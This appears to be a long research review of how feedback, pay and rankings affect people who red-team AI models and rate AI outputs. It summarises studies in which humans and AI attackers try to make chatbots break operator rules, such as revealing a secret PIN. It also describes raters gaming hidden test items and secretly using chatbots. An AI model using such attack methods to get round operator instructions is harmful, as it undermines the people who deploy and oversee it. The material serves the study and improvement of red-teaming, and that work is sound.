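Showing writers the model's answers and offering them a bonus for fooling it tripled their success rate and added about four seconds per question. Suggestions alone worked better, even though those writers were offered no bonus and never saw whether they had fooled the model. For writers who had ordinary suggestions, adding the model's answers and a bonus raised the success rate only from 4.02% to 4.66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

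A good starting point seems to have helped writers find more failures than knowing the result of each attempt did. However, writers could submit an AI suggestion unchanged, so some of the gain came from the AI, and the writers had not necessarily become better at finding failures themselves.

Writers who found more failures did not clearly find more kinds of failure. The researchers didn't count kinds, but the score on other datasets is a rough clue, because varied questions should teach a model more. The best score came from writers who saw the model's answers but got no suggestions, even though their success rate was the second lowest. Writers with suggestions may have stayed close to areas where the AI had already found weaknesses.

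This evidence is weak because each version produced only 2,000 training questions, and Kaushik and colleagues found that trying to fool a model had the opposite effect. In their experiment, BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 other datasets when they trained it on ordinary questions rather than questions written to fool it. How useful a set of failures is for training seems to depend heavily on the models and the amount of data.

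### What people and automated attackers are told

Human red-teamers rarely get feedback as detailed as automated attackers do. In the 38 exercises with human red-teamers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, someone usually judged the results afterwards. In some, the red-teamers marked each reply as acceptable or not, and others used a detailed scheme of harm categories.

Automated attackers, by contrast, often received a numerical score after each attempt and used it to revise the next one. Unlike a bare "failed", a score can show that an attempt came close. This might help people too, especially against well-protected systems where they rarely succeed. But people can often tell from the wording of a reply that they came close, so a score may add little. The review does not compare people who got scores with people who didn't.

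Feffer and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they varied the instructions rather than the feedback and used AI agents in place of people. They took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail. An AI attacker then used each of the 45 versions to write 100 prompts, which it refined against five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results, and another AI judged which had succeeded.

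Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm had a rate of 15.1%, compared with 18.7% for those that didn't.

Removing definitions from human red-teamers' instructions because of this would be a mistake. Only two of the five original sets of instructions contained examples and only two contained definitions, with one containing both, so the differences could come from something else in those sets. A formal definition may also have triggered the AI attacker's safety training and made it refuse, which is not a problem with people. And people may need a definition to recognise a harmful reply.

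The researchers did control how precisely the instructions named the harm, so this part is a true experiment, though the attackers were still AI. The best level of detail depended on the harm. The most specific instructions had the highest success rate for psychological harm (22.7%, against 20.7% for the broadest), but the broadest did best for physical harm (14.6% against 12.5%).

The simulation counted successes, not kinds of failure, though Feffer and colleagues note that instructions also limit which harms an exercise can find.

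### Do red-teamers try harder when they fail?

Red-teamers will fail more often as AI systems become safer, and an OpenAI exercise may offer some evidence on whether this makes them try harder. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the instruction with the most authority when instructions conflict. For example, if a chatbot's operator says a PIN is secret, the chatbot shouldn't reveal it to a user who asks. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the original model, the newly trained one, and a version with an extra check on its replies. The red-teamers refined their attacks as they went.

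| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the red-teamer succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.8 | 36.2% |
| Hardened model | 52.4 | 11.7% |
| Hardened model with an extra check | 43.1 | 7.1% |

Guo and colleagues interpret the extra attempts on the hardened model as greater effort. But people may stop once they succeed, and this alone would raise the average number of attempts when fewer people succeed.

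An extreme example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that everyone who succeeds does so on the first attempt and then stops, while everyone who fails gives up after 51 attempts. With the original model's success rate, the average would be:

0.362 × 1 + 0.638 × 51 = 32.9 attempts

With the hardened model's success rate, it would be:

0.117 × 1 + 0.883 × 51 = 45.2 attempts

The average rises by 12 attempts even though nobody has become more persistent. The actual rise was about 20, so in this example early stopping would explain more than half of it. It could explain even more if the people who succeeded against the original model were also the most patient, because they would make many more attempts when they failed.

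Pay may explain some of the rest. For each combination of system and task type, the organisers usually assigned 17 people and divided a bounty of $510 among those who succeeded. At the average success rates, about six people would get roughly $80 each for the original model, and about two would get roughly $250 each for the hardened model. Red-teamers who realised a task was hard therefore had a financial reason to continue.

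The third system is also hard to reconcile with the idea that failure motivates people. Success was even rarer and each success would have paid even more, yet the average number of attempts fell from 52 to 43. Some people may have concluded that the task was hopeless. Kluger and DeNisi's theory is consistent with both reactions, since people who fail may try harder at first but turn their attention elsewhere if that doesn't work.

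Even if failing did make people persist, their fifty attempts could all be versions of one idea. The exercise measured how often people succeeded at set tasks, not how many kinds of failure they found. It also had no comparison group that received different feedback.

### Feedback that might widen the search

An organiser who wants more kinds of failure could tell red-teamers what the target's replies leave out. For example, she might send these messages.

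| Kind of feedback | What the organiser might write |
|---|---|
| Coverage map | "The team has made 900 attempts on medical advice and 12 on legal advice." |
| Duplicate notice | "This is the same problem as report 61, which we received last week." |
| Severity review | "A doctor has checked this reply. Following the advice could kill someone, so please look for similar cases." |

None of the studies above tested any of these messages on red-teamers, so the case for them is indirect.

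A coverage map could show people which areas the team has neglected. Romero Diaz and colleagues similarly suggest giving question writers charts of which question types were rare in the model's training data. They think this could improve performance and make the dataset more balanced, but they didn't test it. The closest test is the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which linguists' rules against overused patterns brought no benefit beyond the weaknesses they targeted.

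A map would need to show attempts as well as failures. If it showed only that the team had found 30 failures in medical advice and none in legal advice, a red-teamer might conclude that legal advice was safe, when hardly anyone had tested it. She might even switch to medical advice because others were finding failures there. The map can also only show categories that someone thought of, so it should have a place for failures that fit none of them.

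Duplicate notices have somewhat better support, because the updated model in the 20-round experiment had a similar purpose and its writers produced the most varied statements. But that model was meant to make old ideas stop working, whereas a red-teamer can ignore a notice. Red-teamers may also be discouraged to learn that someone else found a failure first. And the notice could be wrong, since two invented citations may look alike but have different causes that need different fixes.

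Red-teamers need to know something about each other's work to avoid duplicates, but organisers may have good reasons to prevent this. Guo and colleagues designed their bounty partly to discourage people from sharing successful attacks, because sharing would have made individuals seem more skilled than they were. Organisers may therefore want red-teamers to work separately if the goal is to measure how hard a system is to break, but to see each other's findings if the goal is to find a wide range of failures.

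Romero Diaz and colleagues found it useful to keep a list of approaches that had worked. They suggest building such a list into the software, along with each approach's success rate. This could help new red-teamers get started, but it could also lead everyone to copy the approach with the highest rate. An organiser who wants variety might do better to show which approaches people have rarely tried.

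Severity reviews would address the separate problem that an alarming reply isn't always dangerous. A chatbot might confidently give instructions for making a poison that wouldn't work. The red-teamer would count this as a success, and only an expert could tell her that the instructions were harmless. Two of the question-writing experiments included a simple form of review, in which writers earned a bonus only after other people confirmed that their questions were valid. But the researchers didn't test how much this confirmation helped, and it didn't assess how much harm a failure could do.

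Some exercises deal with severity in the instructions instead. Feffer and colleagues describe one in which security professionals were told to put serious weaknesses first but also record minor ones. This may be enough for professionals who can already judge how serious a weakness is, but members of the public would probably need more help.

Public competitions could provide good evidence on all three kinds of feedback because they attract many people. In one with at least 1,000 participants, people submitted entries for prize money and the organisers reviewed them. But Feffer and colleagues report no comparison showing whether such reviews changed what people looked for next. Another competition scored red-teamers partly on how many messages they needed, and gave no points to those who went over a limit. This rewards efficiency but also gives people a reason to ignore failures that appear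 only in long conversations.

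## When do scores and rankings lead people to game the measure or give up?

Most scores leave out part of the work, as the message limit in that red-teaming competition did. This omission does little harm when scores are used only as information, but it can do a lot of harm once people's pay or jobs depend on them.

Most of the evidence about people who rate AI systems comes from journalists' interviews. The experiments and surveys involve crowd workers, survey participants and doctors. The explanation of why pay distorts effort comes from economic theory.

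### One score, three uses

Suppose a rater gets 41 of 50 test items right in a week. Her organiser could send her the score privately, along with the nine items she missed. The organiser could also publish a ranking that puts her 30th of 80, or end the contract of anyone who scores below 42.

A rater has no reason to cheat if her score is private and nothing depends on it. If she got the answers from a friend, she would only learn less about her own accuracy. She has some reason to cheat if colleagues will see her ranking, and a much stronger one if her contract depends on the score.

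*Reconsidering performance management to support innovative changes in health care services* (Anell, 2024) compares private scores with scores that affect pay in medicine. In the earlier edition of the Cochrane review, whose 140 trials gave feedback without financial rewards, reports of harmful side effects were "virtually non-existent". Pay-for-performance schemes usually had limited effects on what doctors did and no effect on patient outcomes. Some studies of these schemes found that clinics manipulated their data.

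Nobody randomly assigned clinics to one approach or the other, and the feedback trials mostly concerned simple decisions such as prescribing. Researchers may also have reported few side effects because few of them looked. But you'd expect this difference, since a doctor gains little by falsifying a report that only she will use.

Organisers often use the same score to give raters feedback and to decide their rewards and penalties. In the strictest version of the face-labelling experiment by Hettiachchi and colleagues, the running score shown to workers also affected who got a bonus and who lost access, so workers couldn't treat it simply as advice.

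### Why paying for part of a job can weaken the rest

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is paying teachers by pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity, so teachers may neglect to encourage it. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

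A rater has a similar job. Her organiser can count how many answers she rates, but can't easily see whether she opened every source.

In the simplest version of the model, the worker finds an hour of effort equally hard on any task, so she spends it on whichever task pays most. If rating another answer earns a bonus and opening a source earns nothing, she puts all her effort into rating, even if the bonus is tiny.

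Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will willingly do some work for a fixed wage. Suppose a rater is happy to work 8 hours a day, and her effort and inconvenience from working t hours equal (t − 8)²/2. Suppose the value of her work is the hours she spends rating multiplied by the hours she spends checking sources, so neither is useful without the other.

On a fixed wage, she doesn't mind how she divides the day, so she follows the organiser's request to split it evenly, and the value of her work is 4 × 4 = 16. The organiser then adds a bonus of 1 for each hour's worth of ratings. She now works until the burden of one more hour, t − 8, equals the bonus of 1, so she works 9 hours instead of 8. She spends all of them on rating, and the value falls to 9 × 0 = 0.

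Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best whenever the unmeasured task is essential in this way. Measuring the other task perfectly doesn't help, because the organiser still can't measure the essential one.

Most cases are less extreme, and then a small bonus may be worthwhile. If the organiser can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the model's best bonus is:

bonus = value of one more unit of measured work − (value of one unit of unmeasured work × units displaced)

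Suppose one more rating is worth $1 and displaces half a source check. If a source check is worth $1, the best bonus is $1 − $0.50 = $0.50 per rating. If a source check is worth $3, the formula gives $1 − $1.50 = −$0.50, so the organiser should pay no bonus.

Sometimes doing one task makes another easier. For example, a rater who has opened an article to confirm that it exists can quickly see whether it supports the claim, so a bonus for catching invented citations could improve both kinds of checking. An organiser who wants to pay for performance should look for measures that reward one task and make others easier.

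Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting jobs, so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. One rater could check format and length for a bonus, while a second judged the sources for a fixed wage. But two people would then have to read every answer.

For rating, the weakest part of the argument is its assumption that people work willingly. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviews a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose between answers at random. Someone like that would do little careful checking for a fixed wage.

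### Paying raters to agree

When there are no known answers, an organiser may pay raters for matching each other. Suppose a rater earns 10 cents whenever she makes the same choice as one randomly selected colleague. She looked up the citation in answer B, found that it was invented, and is certain that answer A is better. But B is well written, and she expects 70% of her colleagues to choose it.

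Choosing A, the honest answer, would earn her 3 cents on average, and choosing B, the dishonest one, would earn her 7. If she instead had to match the majority of nine colleagues, each with an independent 70% chance of choosing B, the majority would choose B about 90% of the time. A would then earn her about 1 cent on average, and B about 9.

Her confidence in A doesn't affect these sums. She would also have earned more per hour if she had never looked up the citation.

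*AVeCQ* (2023), which describes a crowdsourcing system, notes that when the final answer depends on what workers say, they may misreport their own views to match what they guess that answer will be. It lists two common remedies, paying everyone the same amount or using only tasks with publicly available right answers. Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities don't solve the problem either, because they also need a right answer.

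Paying raters for agreement works better when most of them are careful. If the rater expected 70% of her colleagues to find the invented citation, she would expect to earn more by reporting it. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, the majority was right about four times in five, so paying for agreement would usually have rewarded the right answer. In the remaining fifth, it would have penalised raters who disagreed with a wrong majority, which is when the organiser most needs somebody to disagree.

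Raters can also make agreement meaningless by coordinating their answers. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) mentions earlier research on groups of crowd workers who decide together which answer to give so that a majority vote confirms it.

### Paying red-teamers for each failure

Suppose a red-teamer earns $10 for every failure she reports. She has found one prompt that makes a chatbot invent citations, and in five minutes she can reword it into another prompt that works. Finding a new kind of failure takes her an hour.

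A red-teamer who is paid $10 per failure can earn $120 an hour by submitting 12 reworded variants of a known failure. She earns only $10 if she spends that hour finding a new one. Searching would pay better only if a new failure earned more than 12 times as much as a variant, or more than 24 times as much if only half of her hour-long searches succeeded.

An organiser could instead halve the payment for each further variant of the same failure. After the first $10, she would earn $5, $2.50, $1.25 and about 63 cents. At five minutes each, those payments work out to $60, $30, $15 and $7.50 an hour. She would stop after about three variants, because the fourth pays less than the $10 an hour she could earn by searching. That may suit the organiser, since a few variants help show whether a failure depends on exact wording.

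Under either scheme, someone has to decide what counts as a new failure, and red-teamers will have a reason to make old failures look new. For example, a red-teamer could change a request for "three peer-reviewed sources" to one for "three court cases", which might expose the same weakness or a different one. Organisers should expect more disputes over what counts as new if they pay more extra for novelty.

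Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws, usually pay more for serious flaws and pay only the first person to report each one. Paying only the first person removes the reward for copying. But someone who finds the same flaw independently and reports it a day later earns nothing, and may be less willing to spend a week looking for the next one.

The shared bounty in the OpenAI exercise did not pay people by volume, since a second success on the same task earned nothing extra. But it would be a poor way to pay for a wide search, because it gave people no reason to look beyond the tasks they were set.

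### Spotting the test items

Known-answer items are expensive to make, so organisers reuse them. Checco and colleagues show how workers could exploit this reuse. They examined a real labelling job in which 230 workers gave 76,183 answers to 13,371 questions, and 4.3% of the questions were known-answer items. Each ordinary question went to five workers, so each known-answer item must have appeared about 21 times on average.

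Workers can detect this pattern only as a group. The researchers built a browser add-on that turns each question into a short code and sends it to a shared server. The server counts how often the group has seen each question and warns members about the common ones. It also matches questions that differ only slightly, so changing a number or a word may not hide a test item.

The researchers then used the job's records to simulate every worker using the add-on and working only on the questions it flagged. Workers could have skipped about half of the questions. Their accuracy on test items would have fallen by about 4% but stayed above the 70% they needed to keep working. In another job, under some conditions, workers could have finished in a fifth of the time.

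The simulation shows that workers could cheat, not that they do. The cheating also depends on many workers taking part. If only a tenth had joined in, the time saved would have been negligible.

In a separate experiment, 244 real workers behaved much better. They read reviews of shoes and clothes and decided whether each mentioned a problem with size or fit. One question in five was a test item, and for one group the add-on correctly flagged all of these. These workers spent longer on the flagged questions but no less time on the task overall. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers without the add-on.

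Checco and colleagues suggest that people worked better because they no longer worried about invisible monitoring. But the comparison group may have been weak. Its workers, who didn't have the add-on, got only 66% of the ordinary questions right, while workers in an earlier pilot got about 90% of them right, also without the add-on. The workers who had the add-on also knew that the task's designer had supplied it, so they had less to hide than people who were secretly sharing answers.

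Raters can identify visible test items more easily than hidden ones because the feedback reveals them. In this experiment, workers learned whether to trust the add-on by getting a test item wrong and seeing the platform's error message. An organiser who explains every mistake on a test item also reveals which items raters could share.

*The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a newsletter's summary of press reports, describes private WhatsApp groups where labellers exchange advice and learn tricks. These include using AI models to do the work and keeping several accounts in case the platform suspends one.

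### Letting an AI do the rating

Crowd workers were using AI soon after chatbots became popular. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise texts. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and the style of the summaries that 33–46% had used a language model. A later study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found a rate of about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI.

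In a more recent survey, reported in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the researchers surveyed about 800 people on Prolific and promised that admitting to AI use would not affect their chances of joining future studies. Some people may still not have admitted it.

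*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers instead of workers. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who had run more studies and so had more chances to notice it. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

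None of these figures measures how many people use AI to rate AI outputs. They all concern written answers, where AI use leaves clues such as odd phrasing. A rater who asks a chatbot whether A or B is better and then clicks on its choice leaves almost no such clues.

Cox's interviews show that contractors use AI to do their tasks in at least some AI-training work. Companies that supply contractors for OpenAI have fired several for this, and one contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and said they had "felt no joy in the work". Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

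A rater who copies a capable model's verdicts could score higher on test items than one who thinks for herself. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* found that AI-written responses were of high quality but very similar to each other. The developer would be paying for a human opinion but getting an AI's, possibly from a model that misses the same errors as the one that wrote the answer.

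Feedback also becomes pointless when a rater has a chatbot make the judgement. If an organiser explains why a citation was false, the explanation goes to someone who never made the mistake.

An organiser also can't be sure who is behind an account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI-training companies and research platforms, including Outlier and Prolific. Companies such as Outlier pay different wages in different countries, which makes an account from a richer country worth buying. The person who passed the entry test may not be the person doing the work, and the two scores in a message such as "You got 41 right this week, up from 36" could belong to different people.

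Asking raters to explain their choices used to provide some protection against gaming, because writing a plausible reason took effort. That protection was never very strong, as the stock phrases in Nangia and colleagues' experiment showed. Raters can now have a chatbot write a different, convincing explanation every time.

### What the defences cost

Most defences against gaming make feedback less useful or cost a good deal of expert time.

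| Defence | What it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New hidden test items | Recognising test items | Experts must write them, and raters learn nothing from them |
| Delayed scores | Working out which items were tests | Raters may have forgotten the item |
| Review of severity and novelty | Earning money from trivial or repeated failures | Someone must read every report before payment |
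| Blocking copy and paste | Using a chatbot | Honest raters can't paste a title into a search engine |
| Fixed pay | Gaining anything by gaming | No reward for extra care |

Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of test items from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a labelling job, because experts' time is expensive. In their simulations, showing the least-used test items first made no significant difference. Generating test items automatically costs less per item but takes careful design, because software that looks for similar questions will still detect items with only superficial changes.

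Test items take up a smaller share of the work when the same people stay for a long time. Hettiachchi and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that the number of test items should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Someone who labels 100 items would therefore need 10 tests, or one for every 10 labels, while someone who labels 10,000 would need 100, or one for every 100. Checco and colleagues also found that gaming is harder when a few long-serving workers do most of the labeling, because test items then repeat less often. They think better task design could help retain workers.

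Delaying scores is a compromise between showing raters the test items and hiding them. If a rater gets the whole week's results on Friday, she can't use them to warn a colleague about a test item on Monday. The organiser could describe the kinds of mistake she made without showing the items, so they can be reused. But if she can't see the items, a message such as "You missed two invented citations" is less helpful, and she can't challenge a mistake in the answer key.

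Reviewing red-teamers' reports can take more time than the red-teaming. At the rate in the earlier example, ten people producing variants for five hours would submit 600 reports. An expert who needed ten minutes for each would take 100 hours. A programme could first group similar reports so the expert reads only a few from each group. But the grouping might put a new and serious failure in with forty harmless ones, where the expert could miss it.

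Simple deterrents reduce AI use but don't stop it. In the summarising study, telling workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copying and pasting, cut the estimated rate of AI use by about half. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers and found that, among those who had taken precautions, about two-thirds had used warnings and a third had disabled copying and pasting. They caution that warnings might also give some people the idea of using AI.

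Some organisers deliberately withhold explanations. Cox quotes instructions telling contractors who review other contractors' work not to say why they suspect AI use, because this would make it "easier for them to hide". The instructions also describe AI detection tools as unreliable, forbid their use, and tell reviewers to look for an overall pattern.

Penalising raters suspected of using AI makes sense as a way to catch cheats, but an honest rater who writes stiffly or works fast can face an accusation she can't disprove. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of AI users and wrongly accuse 5% of everyone else. If 300 of 1,000 raters use AI, reviewers will accuse 240 of them and 35 innocent people, so about one accusation in eight will be false. If warnings reduce the number of AI users to 150, reviewers will accuse 120 of them and about 43 innocent people, so more than a quarter of accusations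 will be false. As prevention improves, penalties should therefore become milder or require stronger evidence.

### Staying and trying less

Someone who has lost interest may leave, or may stay and put in less effort. The organiser will notice if someone leaves, but may not notice that a rater has stopped reading the answers.

The contractor who sometimes chose at random told Cox that at other times they deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the model. They doubted it made much difference among hundreds of raters. One person probably doesn't matter much, but several could. Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer answer A. If one rater in ten chooses at random, A's share falls to 86%. If one in ten deliberately chooses the answer they think is worse, it falls to 82%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.82 in the first case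 and by almost a third, to 1.52, in the second.

The contractor felt guilty about doing this kind of work at all, so it would be wrong to blame their behavior on scores or rankings. Better feedback is unlikely to help someone who objects to the job, though hidden test items might catch them.

Close monitoring may reduce effort among people who don't object to it. Checco and colleagues cite research linking electronic surveillance at work with less trust in managers, and say that surveillance can reduce effort. Anell argues that people work partly because they enjoy a task and want the approval of others, and that paying for particular actions can make them feel controlled. Neither tested this on raters, and the link between surveillance and low trust may arise because unhappy workplaces are more likely to introduce surveillance.

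An unreliable target could have a similar effect. Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, often have accuracy targets. Suppose the target is 95% and a manager checks 50 decisions a week, so a moderator needs at least 48 right. By chance, a moderator who is right 96% of the time in the long run will miss the target in about a third of weeks, while one who is right only 90% of the time will meet it in about one week in nine.

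The first moderator could easily conclude that trying harder makes no difference. She might also start predicting what the manager will say instead of applying the rules, since her score depends on the manager's opinion. Paying raters to agree with the majority creates the same incentive, except that here she only has to agree with one person.

Leaderboards exaggerate luck even more. Suppose 80 equally skilled raters would each get 80% of test items right in the long run. If they each do 50 items, the top score will typically be about 92% and the bottom one about 66%. That 26-point gap is due to chance, and a different rater will probably be last the next week.

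Trials of leaderboards among AI raters are hard to find, so it isn't known how often leaderboards make raters give up. Kluger and DeNisi found that discouraging messages tend to reduce performance, which gives some cause for concern, but they found no significant effect of comparison in general. An organiser who wants to use comparisons could first collect several weeks of results, or tell people only whether they are clearly above or below a standard.

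### Leaving

In the product-review experiment, writers left more often when someone assessed their work, and most often when they had to assess it themselves. Self-assessment was extra work, so people may have left to avoid the checklist rather than a poor assessment. An organiser might be glad to lose poor performers, but a careful rater with better-paid alternatives can leave just as easily.

Rejection gives people a more direct reason to leave, because it can mean that they have worked for nothing. In the IBM study, the outside company rejected 309 conversations, which represent about 155 to 230 hours of work. Annotators weren't paid for that work unless they could repair the conversations and resubmit them. If a rater earns $10 for an hour's work but isn't paid for a quarter of her submissions, her actual wage is $7.50 an hour.

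Researchers reject work on fairly weak evidence. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, and seven withheld payment. They relied most often on an AI-like style and unusually fast work, and only five used automated detectors. Fast work may justify excluding an answer whatever the cause, but it is weak evidence of cheating.

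These losses fall on people with little security. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, says that AI data workers often have low pay, insecure contracts and limited protections. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that outsourcing companies in the industry face accusations of underpayment and wage theft. Harsh penalties may encourage some of the cheating they are meant to prevent, because someone who might lose her income over one disputed judgement has a reason to keep a spare account.

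Red-teamers may also leave because of what they have to read. Zhang and colleagues point out that red-teamers help create the harmful material they are exposed to, and that their ability to cope depends partly on skills such as resilience. The researchers call for research into safeguards but don't report testing any.

Rewards could make disturbing material harder to bear. If pay rises with severity, people earn the most for the most disturbing material. If a leaderboard counts failures found per week, anyone who takes two days off after reading instructions for self-harm will drop down it. An organiser could instead count failures found per hour worked, and let people refuse a type of material without affecting their rank or pay. Time off would then no longer lower their score, though it is unknown whether these changes would keep people in the job longer.

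### When bonuses and rankings raise quality

Bonuses sometimes work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites a 2011 study by Harris, which found that rewards based on test items made crowd workers more accurate. In the experiment on wheelchair access, a bonus for accurate labels led to a small gain, but the work took much longer.

In the face-labelling experiment, by contrast, accuracy was much lower with a bonus for photographs with more faces. That bonus rewarded the amount of work and wasn't guaranteed, whereas the wheelchair-access bonus rewarded correct labels. The tasks differed in other ways, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also suggests that paying for correctness is better than paying for volume. They note that manufacturers who pay workers by the piece often also monitor quality closely.

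Raters are hard to score on preference comparisons because many have no clear right answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes using comparisons with highly certain answers as test items. This protects careful raters from being marked wrong on a matter of taste. But if every test item is obvious, raters may learn that only the obvious comparisons affect their pay and stop thinking about the close ones. An organiser could add some hard comparisons that experts have discussed and agreed on, though these would cost more.

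The same paper also mentions a method from Shah and Zhou (2016) that designs payments so that workers answer only when they are confident and skip the rest. This could suit rating, since a skipped item can go to a second person. Skipping would need limits, or raters might skip everything that took time.

The best evidence for rankings comes from the medical trials, where comparison with top performers was associated with larger improvements. Raters could benefit in the same way if they also learn how the best raters work, and if nobody can reach the top of the ranking by sharing test items.

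## How can a team tell whether its feedback taught anyone anything?

Suppose an organiser starts sending raters weekly feedback in January, and by March their average accuracy on test items has risen from 81% to 86%. The feedback may have worked, but an average can also rise without anyone's judgement improving. To tell which happened, the organiser needs a comparison group and probably more raters than she expects.

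Most of the evidence here comes from crowd workers who labelled images and from medicine and psychology. The statistics apply to any job where answers are right or wrong.

### Why a score can rise when nobody has learned

The weakest raters may have left. In this invented team of ten, nobody improves:

| | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Five strong raters | 90% each | 90% each |
| Three average raters | 80% each | 80% each |
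| Two weak raters | 60% each | Left |
| Team average | 81% | 86% |

The organiser could have spotted this by looking only at the eight who stayed, since they averaged 86% in January too.

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar result. The researchers asked 1,134 crowd workers to check whether short descriptions matched images, and rated each worker on the last 30 test items. They rejected work from some workers if their rating fell below 96%, and from others if it fell below 70%. Some workers in each group could see their rating. Neither the limit nor seeing the rating significantly changed accuracy, but of the 267 workers who had the 96% limit and could see their rating, 200 stopped working once they fell below it.

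So the visible score mainly affected who stayed. But the test items were deliberately obvious, and a rating doesn't explain what someone did wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations would also have failed.

Comparing veterans with newcomers also doesn't show whether anyone learned. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), crowd workers marked disease names in medical texts. Those who completed at least 100 texts averaged 0.79 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.76 for all workers. The difference could come from practice or from better workers staying longer.

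Organisers often combine teaching raters with replacing them. *MultiWorldBench* (2026) went over practice mistakes with its video annotators before the main work, then inspected a fifth of each batch and gave any batch with more than 10% errors to someone else. That's a sensible way to get good labels, but reassigning those batches would have improved the labels even if the reviews had taught nothing. Nangia and colleagues likewise combined feedback with selection, and the groups that Rosenthal and colleagues compared at IBM differed in pay and experience.

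Very low scores also tend to rise by themselves. *Regression to the mean* (2005) explains that an unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by one closer to the average. The effect is more noticeable when measurements are noisy and when researchers follow up only people they selected based on their first score.

Raters who are retrained because they scored low will tend to do better on the next test even if the retraining taught them nothing. *MENLO* (2025), a study of AI writing in 47 languages, retrained annotators who scored below 80% on a test, for example. Suppose 100 raters, each right 80% of the time in the long run, take a 20-item test. About 37 will score below 80% by chance, and those 37 will average about 71%. If they take another test without any retraining, they will average about 80%, and about 23 of them will pass. A team that had retrained them in between could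 mistake this 9-point rise for an effect of the retraining. To measure the real effect, the team could retrain a random half of the low scorers and compare the two halves on the next test.

Raters may also score higher because they remember test items or have shared the answers. A rater who gets 80% of new items right will score 84% if one test item in five is a repeat she remembers. Hata and colleagues wrote 11,290 different test items to prevent this.

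A rater's score can also rise because the work has become easier. Suppose she correctly judges 90% of citations and 60% of statistics. If half of her test items are citations and the rest are statistics, she will score 75%. If the next month's chatbot cites more sources and the share of citations rises to 80%, she will score 84%. In the experiment on wheelchair access by Laux and colleagues, people became more accurate as they labelled more photographs, but mainly on entrances that were barrier-free. How much a team appears to improve on such a task therefore depends on how many of the entrances it sees are barrier-free. It's safer to fix the mix of test items in advance and report the scores for each type separately.

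### How much luck is in one rater's score

A rater who is right 85% of the time won't get exactly 85% every week. The typical size of the chance error, called the standard error, on 20 test items is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 20) = 0.08, or 8 points

A rater whose true accuracy is 85%, scored on 20 items a week, will score between 77% and 93% in about two weeks out of three. The standard error of the difference between two weeks' scores is about 11 points, so a team that congratulates her on a 10-point rise would often be praising luck. Reducing the standard error of her score to 3 points would take 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03² = 142 items, or about seven weeks of scoring.

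Whether a ranking means anything also depends on how much raters really differ. In *The Reliability of Provider Profiling* (2009), a tutorial on scoring doctors for the research organisation RAND, John Adams defines reliability as:

variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance due to chance)

Hata and colleagues found that long-serving workers on one checking task differed in accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If raters' true accuracy varies that much, and chance adds a standard deviation of 8 points to a 20-item score, the score's reliability is 4² / (4² + 8²) = 0.2. Chance would then account for 80% of the variation in the weekly ranking. In a more mixed group, with a standard deviation of 9 points in true accuracy, it would still account for 44%.

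Adams calculated how often scores put people in the wrong group. With a reliability of 0.2, 54% of those who truly belong in the top quarter miss it. Out of 100 raters, only about 11 of the 25 in the published top quarter would belong there, compared with about six if the names were picked at random. With 142 items per rater, about 17 of the 25 would belong there.

Real scoring systems have this problem too. *Misclassification Risk of Tier-Based Physician Quality Performance Systems* estimated that three ways of grading 23,085 American doctors would put between 4.5% and 25.7% of them in the wrong tier. Bad luck may also have led some of Hata and colleagues' workers to leave. The 96% limit allowed only one mistake in 30 test items. A worker who was right 95.5% of the time, the median in a pilot study, would have scored below the limit about 39% of the time.

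Chance errors largely cancel out across a group. If 100 raters each do 20 items, the standard error of their average is less than a point. A team can therefore learn whether feedback works from tests that are far too short to identify the best raters.

### Running a fair trial

The organiser should decide at random who gets feedback. The others should do the same work, including the same test items, for the same pay, but without seeing their results. Otherwise the feedback group might improve because of the extra practice.

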